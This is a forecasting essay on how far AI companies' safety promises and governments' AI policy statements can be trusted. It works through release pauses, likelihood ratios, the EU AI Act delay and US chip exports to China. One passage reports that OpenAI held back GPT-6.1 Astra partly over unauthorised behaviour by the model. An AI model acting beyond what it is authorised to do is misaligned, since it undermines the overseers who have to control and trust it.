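Published policies rank lower than they might seem to, because the company that wrote the policy can also rewrite it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*), and Constantin reported the same day that it was rewriting the framework. The new version may well turn out to be stricter. But a forecaster who had predicted OpenAI's behaviour from the old one would have lost the basis for the forecast just when a threshold came into play. (California can now fine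 large developers that break their own published frameworks, which makes breaking one more expensive but doesn't stop a company from changing it.)

Contracts are stronger because the other party has to agree to any change, but outsiders, including most forecasters, seldom see the terms. Anthropic has published some of its terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and now has staff working inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms are more useful to a forecaster than a general promise of openness because a reader can check whether the reports appear.

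A securities filing is the best source for facts, such as revenue or money already committed to chips. It is less reliable for plans, because American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with adequate warnings. Filings also list almost everything that could go wrong. Lawyers would include a line saying that safety work may delay products whether or not anyone expected a delay, so the line's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Some figures in investor pitches could not be refuted by any company's results. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions Anthropic's claim, before its share offering, of a total market of $30 trillion, which is an estimate of everything that AI might one day be sold for.

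Anthropic's listing on the stock market on 19 November 2026 also made false claims in its informal statements riskier, because shareholders can sue over a materially false claim in an essay as well as one in a filing. When Amodei wrote eleven days later that no security incident had caused the delay, he had more to lose by lying than he would have had a month earlier.

The ranking should only be a starting point, since an admission against the company's interest, even in an interview, can outweigh a confident sentence in a policy. A vague statement such as "We may slow down" would be weak evidence in any of the five channels, because no later event could show that it was wrong.

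### What outsiders can check

The best evidence of a company's priorities is how it divides its chips between training, serving customers and safety research, but companies hardly ever publish this. Outsiders can see total spending, data centre construction and, occasionally, a figure such as the cost of OpenAI's monitoring. Large new chip orders show that a company isn't planning for a long pause, but they don't show that its talk of slowing down is false, because it may use the chips to serve customers.

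*Staff.* *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work during 2026, and that more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were moving at the end of November. By the spring, job advertisements, professional profiles and the names on research papers will show whether those people are still doing safety work. Resignations are also informative. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI before most outsiders knew that anything was wrong with its 20% pledge.

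Outsiders can check a promise about releases on the day a model comes out. Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it has better classifiers, the software that detects misuse. If it puts such a model on general sale in January without explaining how the classifiers have improved, the statement was a poor guide to what the company would do.

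A forecaster should look at whether outside evaluators publish their findings, how much the company redacts, and whether they saw the model before or after its release. Evaluators may also be the only outsiders able to check some of the new promises. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving later models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, presents this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. Without evaluators' access, nobody outside the company could see a breach. Outsiders also can't judge Amodei's figure of more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed without knowing how serious they were or how many remain.

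A promise to resume something once a condition is met is harder to test when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the judgement entirely to OpenAI. A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. This is easier to test, because OpenAI would be doing what it recommended if it published such documents for its next runs or let evaluators confirm that they exist.

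### Investors, regulators and recruits

AI companies have at least three audiences to please, and each wants to hear something different. This can make the companies' public statements more or less credible.

Investors want growth, so one would expect them to punish a delay, which would make announcing one a costly signal. But Anthropic's shares rose on the day that Amodei disclosed its delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or a ban, or they may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading can't settle which. If investors do reward restraint, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, and the announcement deserves a lower likelihood ratio. Anthropic may also have waited until it had raised money before publishing the essay that announced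 the delay. The essay came out less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, although a spokesperson had mentioned the delay to Axios on 24 November.

Anthropic may also have lost only a little ground to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had paused training that autumn as well, so Anthropic may have fallen behind its closest rival by much less than six weeks.

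Companies that fear regulation and companies that want it both have reason to talk about slowing down. A company trying to avoid a strict law has reason to look as if it can restrain itself. A company that wants a law to bind its rivals, as Amodei says he does, has reason to show that restraint is possible and that it is bearing the burden alone. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress met and suspected a trick. The timing doesn't prove one, but a forecaster should expect more statements of this kind in the weeks before important hearings.

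Some restraint isn't voluntary. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A company can present such a delay as its own caution. OpenAI disclosed its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, and nobody outside can say how much the meeting influenced that decision.

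Recruits and current staff are the hardest audience for a company to fool because they can see what happens inside. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, so rivals may adopt it partly because of a preference that candidates don't have.

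Staff can hold a company to its promises only if they are willing to leave or talk to journalists. Several employees told Axios in November that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A statement that a company's safety staff repeat in public deserves more weight than one that only its press office makes. A company's promises also become less credible when someone who would normally defend it leaves.

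When a company has to address all these people at once, it tends to write sentences that none of them can object to. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The two aims may be compatible, but the document doesn't specify a limit, so it is consistent with almost any decision OpenAI might make in 2027.

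Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Amodei wouldn't announce a fake pause now, because he would lose trust for little gain, but that he might if superintelligence were only months away. Forecasters who think superintelligence is close should therefore put less trust in every company's safety promises, even if the company has kept them so far.

### Will a company hold back a finished model?

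Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

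A forecaster might ask whether Anthropic or OpenAI will announce, between 5 December 2026 and 31 March 2027, that it is holding back a particular trained model for safety or security reasons. Reports from unnamed employees don't count, and neither does a delay in starting to train. The question has to exclude training delays because the coverage mixed them up with release delays. The summary above Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Amodei had delayed its pretraining, which comes months before.

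At least three earlier announcements would have counted. OpenAI held back its open-weight model in July 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

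If such announcements arrive at random at a steady rate of r a month, the chance of at least one in t months is 1 − e^(−rt). For the period of about 3.8 months, the three announcements in the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026 give a chance of 39%, and the two in the eight months from April to November 2026 give 61%. The higher figure reflects how much more dangerous models have become, but its count starts in a month with an announcement, which exaggerates the rate. A reasonable base rate is 50%.

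The replies to Axios add little evidence that the companies will hold back a model. Suppose a company that will hold one back has a 90% chance of giving such a reply. One that won't has perhaps a 75% chance, because a journalist has just told it that its own staff are frightened and a reassuring reply is easy to give. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2. Both companies were answering the same story under the same pressure, so the two replies should count as one piece of evidence.

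Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence. The company has paused general releases, as Eadicicco (2026) also reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and this has delayed some launches. Together with the staff moves, this might justify a ratio of 1.5. The ratio would be higher if the recent base rate didn't already reflect the same growing caution.

The forecast is lower partly because Anthropic won't begin pretraining its next generation until January at the earliest, so it will have few newly finished models to hold back by March. Its pause already covers new frontier models in general, so it may never need to announce a decision about a particular one. A company can also hold a model back quietly, though leaks make that difficult. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. A ratio of 0.8 accounts for these factors.

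| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1.00 | 50% |
| Replies to Axios | 1.2 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Release pause and staff moves | 1.5 | 1.80 | 64% |
| Few new models, and quiet delays | 0.8 | 1.44 | 59% |

The forecast is about 60%. The ratios are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably reach 50% or 70%. The replies to Axios have little effect on the forecast unless one takes them at face value. Giving them a ratio of 3 would raise it to 78%.

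Estimating each company separately is a useful check. If Anthropic has a 35% chance of making such an announcement and OpenAI has a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.65 × 0.60, or 61%. But a frightening incident at one company would make both more cautious, so the two aren't quite independent and the combined figure is slightly lower.

Small changes to the question would change the answer much more than any of these adjustments. If a safety delay counted without a new announcement, the probability would be above 95%, because Anthropic's pause was already in force at the end of November. If the original question also required the model to remain unreleased for six months, the probability might be about 20% (the 60% multiplied by a one-in-three chance that the delay lasts that long). The open-weight model was delayed only 25 days. GPT-6.1 Astra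 is harder to classify because the Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described its October launch as cancelled, while the Associated Press described it as delayed, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The question would have to specify whether a successor counts as a release.

The forecaster should then update the forecast as events unfold. Amodei has said that he may extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension would raise the forecast only a little, because it would show that the company's standards can constrain what it does but would also leave fewer new models to hold back. A general release of a new frontier model by Anthropic in January would lower the forecast. If neither company has announced anything by the end of January, the forecast should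 fall to about 36%, because half of the period will have passed.

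## What governments say they will do about AI

An AI company can postpone its own model without asking anyone. Governments have more power, but their plans for AI often depend on a parliament, a foreign government or engineers who still have to write the technical rules. In those cases, a forecaster has to predict what these others will do, as well as whether officials mean what they say.

### The EU's "no pause"

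The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under the original timetable, most of these duties would have started on 2 August 2026.

By the summer of 2025, companies were asking for a delay to the EU's AI Act. On 4 July, Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). On 22 September, another Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

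The Parliament passed the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

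Late technical standards were the clearest warning that the rules would be delayed. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows the official European standards, so companies need those standards to know what to build. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, shows that the two European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. In June the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that deadline too. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites both the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities as reasons for the delay.

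Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that member states and the Commission's own technology chief had also supported the idea of a delay at a ministerial meeting. Pinsent Masons (2025) noted that the Polish government had drafted proposals to "stop the clock" on laws the EU had already passed, as the EU had just done with its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. The Commission said in a consultation open until 18 July that it was considering changes to the high-risk rules.

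The best-known sign was probably the weakest. The day before the denial, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Companies facing expensive rules nearly always ask for more time, so the letter was weak evidence that they would get it. The technology chief's support deserved much more weight, because the chief's own institution would have to write the proposal.

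The Commission had good reason to deny a delay whether or not one was coming, since companies that expected a delay would stop preparing. Regnier may also have been honest. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, he based his firm position on the Commission's legal duty to meet the Act's deadlines. He was describing the law as it then stood, which the Commission could not change without the Parliament and the Council.

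Suppose that, before considering the denial, a forecaster had put the chance that the Commission would propose a delay at 55% and the chance that lawmakers would then pass it in time at 75%, which gives a 41% chance of a delay. If the Commission would issue a denial in 90% of cases where it later proposed a delay and 95% of cases where it didn't, the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and lowers the forecast only to 40%. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.36, while a forecaster who believed Regnier and said 5% would have scored 0.90.

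Volman's wording was narrower than the headlines about it. The EU never adopted an overall moratorium, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on schedule in August 2025.

Late standards could now affect the December 2027 date too. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to whether the standards and other support were ready, but lawmakers set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By October 2026, 14 months after the second missed deadline, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only given itself more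 time.

A second delay would need another law. The law that made the first delay took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose the next one by about 27 March 2027 for it to take effect in time. A forecaster might start with a 25% chance that the date moves again, and cut it to below 10% if the Commission has proposed nothing by the start of April. The forecast should stay above zero because EU lawmakers can move faster when they agree.

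### Nvidia's chips and China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. To stay within the limits, the American chipmaker Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Between those decisions, the two governments agreed to a truce in their tariff war, which was probably the best public sign that the halt wouldn't last. Because Congress hadn't voted the halt into law, the administration could end it on its own.

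US permission to sell chips in China didn't guarantee sales. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China could be a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products. By September, Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) was describing growing resistance from Beijing, which had come to believe that Chinese chips were at least as good as the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell.

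Trump had also hinted for months that he might allow a reduced version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. After he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that autumn, officials said the two hadn't discussed it. The Wire China quotes the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, saying on 4 November that Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time". That statement held up, since a year later the United States was still banning sales of its most advanced chips. But a forecaster who inferred that the controls as a whole would stay as tight would soon have been wrong.

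In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department followed through about a month later, in January, with a rule allowing officials to review licence applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

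In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was holding up sales by issuing its own import licences one case at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each buyer's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

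By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A full year at that pace would bring in less than a fifth of Huang's $50 billion. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said, without explaining why, that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast.

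Suppose that in December 2025 a forecaster had given 80% both to "the US government will formally allow H200 exports by the end of January" and to "at least 100,000 H200s will reach mainland China by the end of June". Only the first happened, so the forecasts would have had Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.64 (lower is better). Trump's announcement was strong evidence on the first question because he controlled the answer. The second also depended on Xi's government, because either government can stop this trade by itself. Xi's government had already pushed back against the H20, and in November 2025 it went further and told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, according to ARY News' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*.

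The latest tightening of the controls followed the same pattern. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate hasn't. On 16 November 2026, a few days after Huang resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the same problem. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, unless they are American-owned.

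The rule could be undone, as the April 2025 halt was, though a law would be harder to undo. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, notes that the administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi during a fragile trade truce. Huang has since returned as chief executive, and when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips reaching China that "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, sounds just as determined in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

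Agreement between the two parties' leaders on the committee is better evidence than a promise from either alone. But a bill that only the House has passed dies when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters must start again. If a forecaster gives a new chip law a 60% chance in the Senate, 80% in the House if the Senate passes it, and 60% of getting Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, the chance that it becomes law is about 29%, even if everyone who spoke at the hearing was sincere.

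### A promise that needed one signature

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. By the end of that year, Donald Trump had promised to cancel it on his first day back in office, and the Republican Party put its repeal in its 2024 platform. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

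The legal form of Biden's policy pointed to this outcome. A president can revoke an executive order without approval from a court or legislature, and Trump had little reason to keep one his supporters disliked. New presidents often cancel a predecessor's orders without having promised to, so the pledge was more useful for predicting when Trump would act than whether he would.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, federal agencies had been carrying it out for more than a year, and the revocation didn't undo what they had already done. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review those measures and decide which to change. A forecaster who expected every measure to disappear on the first day would have been too early.

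A president's executive orders on AI may not outlast their term, because the next president can easily revoke them. A forecaster asked whether one of Trump's current orders will still be in force in 2030 has to allow for a new president in January 2029, whatever Trump says about the policy now.

### Could the speaker act alone?

| Statement | Who else had to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, from 2023: he will revoke Biden's AI order on day one | Nobody | He revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
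| Commission, July 2025: no pause in the AI Act | Standards bodies and national governments, for the duties to work | The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months |
| US government, July 2025: Nvidia may sell the H20 in China again | Beijing and Chinese buyers | Beijing was resisting by September |
| Trump, December 2025: Nvidia may sell the H200 in China | Beijing and Chinese buyers | US rule within weeks, few deliveries, and a halt by November 2026 |

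Only one promise in the table was fully kept, and it was the only one that didn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. This is to be expected, since each additional party that has to cooperate makes an announced policy less likely to happen.

The AI Act is a harder case for this test than the table suggests. Under the law as it stood, the high-risk duties would have started automatically on 2 August 2026, while a delay needed the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to act. If a forecaster had asked only who had to act for the law to change, the test would have supported the denial. Asking who has to act for the policy to work gives a better answer, because the standards bodies and national governments were late, which gave lawmakers a reason to change the law.

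A speaker who can act alone may still not want to. Trump needed no vote in Congress for most of his tariff threats, yet he carried out only a quarter to a third of them. A decision that one person can make quickly can also be reversed quickly, as the H20 halt was. The test is therefore most useful for questions with a near deadline, and less useful for predicting whether a policy will still be in force years later.

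### Why these cases give no rate

It is easy to find a sign that pointed to an outcome once the outcome is known, as with Putin's essay on Ukraine. Even without this hindsight problem, a few successes would prove little. Three promises chosen at random would all be kept 34% of the time if governments kept 70% of their AI promises, and 12.5% of the time if they kept half.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. The EU's original AI timetable had six stages, and three started on time: the bans on certain practices in February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed both groups of high-risk duties and the deadline for each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can test AI systems. Someone who remembers only these delays would say that the EU failed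 to keep to its timetable. The three late stages all depended on technical standards or on national governments. This comparison within a single law gives the test some support, though the law was chosen because it was delayed.

A proper sample would start from the statements, not the outcomes. Researchers could take every press briefing, official speech and published plan from a fixed list of governments between, say, January 2023 and December 2025, and extract every statement about a specific AI measure that has a deadline or can be given a standard one, such as 12 months. The sample would have to include denials and dull announcements that nobody reported. Most of the statements would probably be dull, such as an announcement that an agency will publish guidance by June.

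For each statement, one group of researchers would record who else had to act, using only documents from before the outcome. A second group, who hadn't seen those records, would judge whether the measure happened on time, late, in a weaker form or not at all.

If governments keep 80% of the promises they can carry out alone and 50% of those that depend on others, researchers would need about 40 promises of each kind to detect the difference reliably. They could probably find that many in a few months of official announcements. But statements about the same law or trade dispute tend to turn out true or false together, so Regnier's and Volman's denials should count as little more than one statement.
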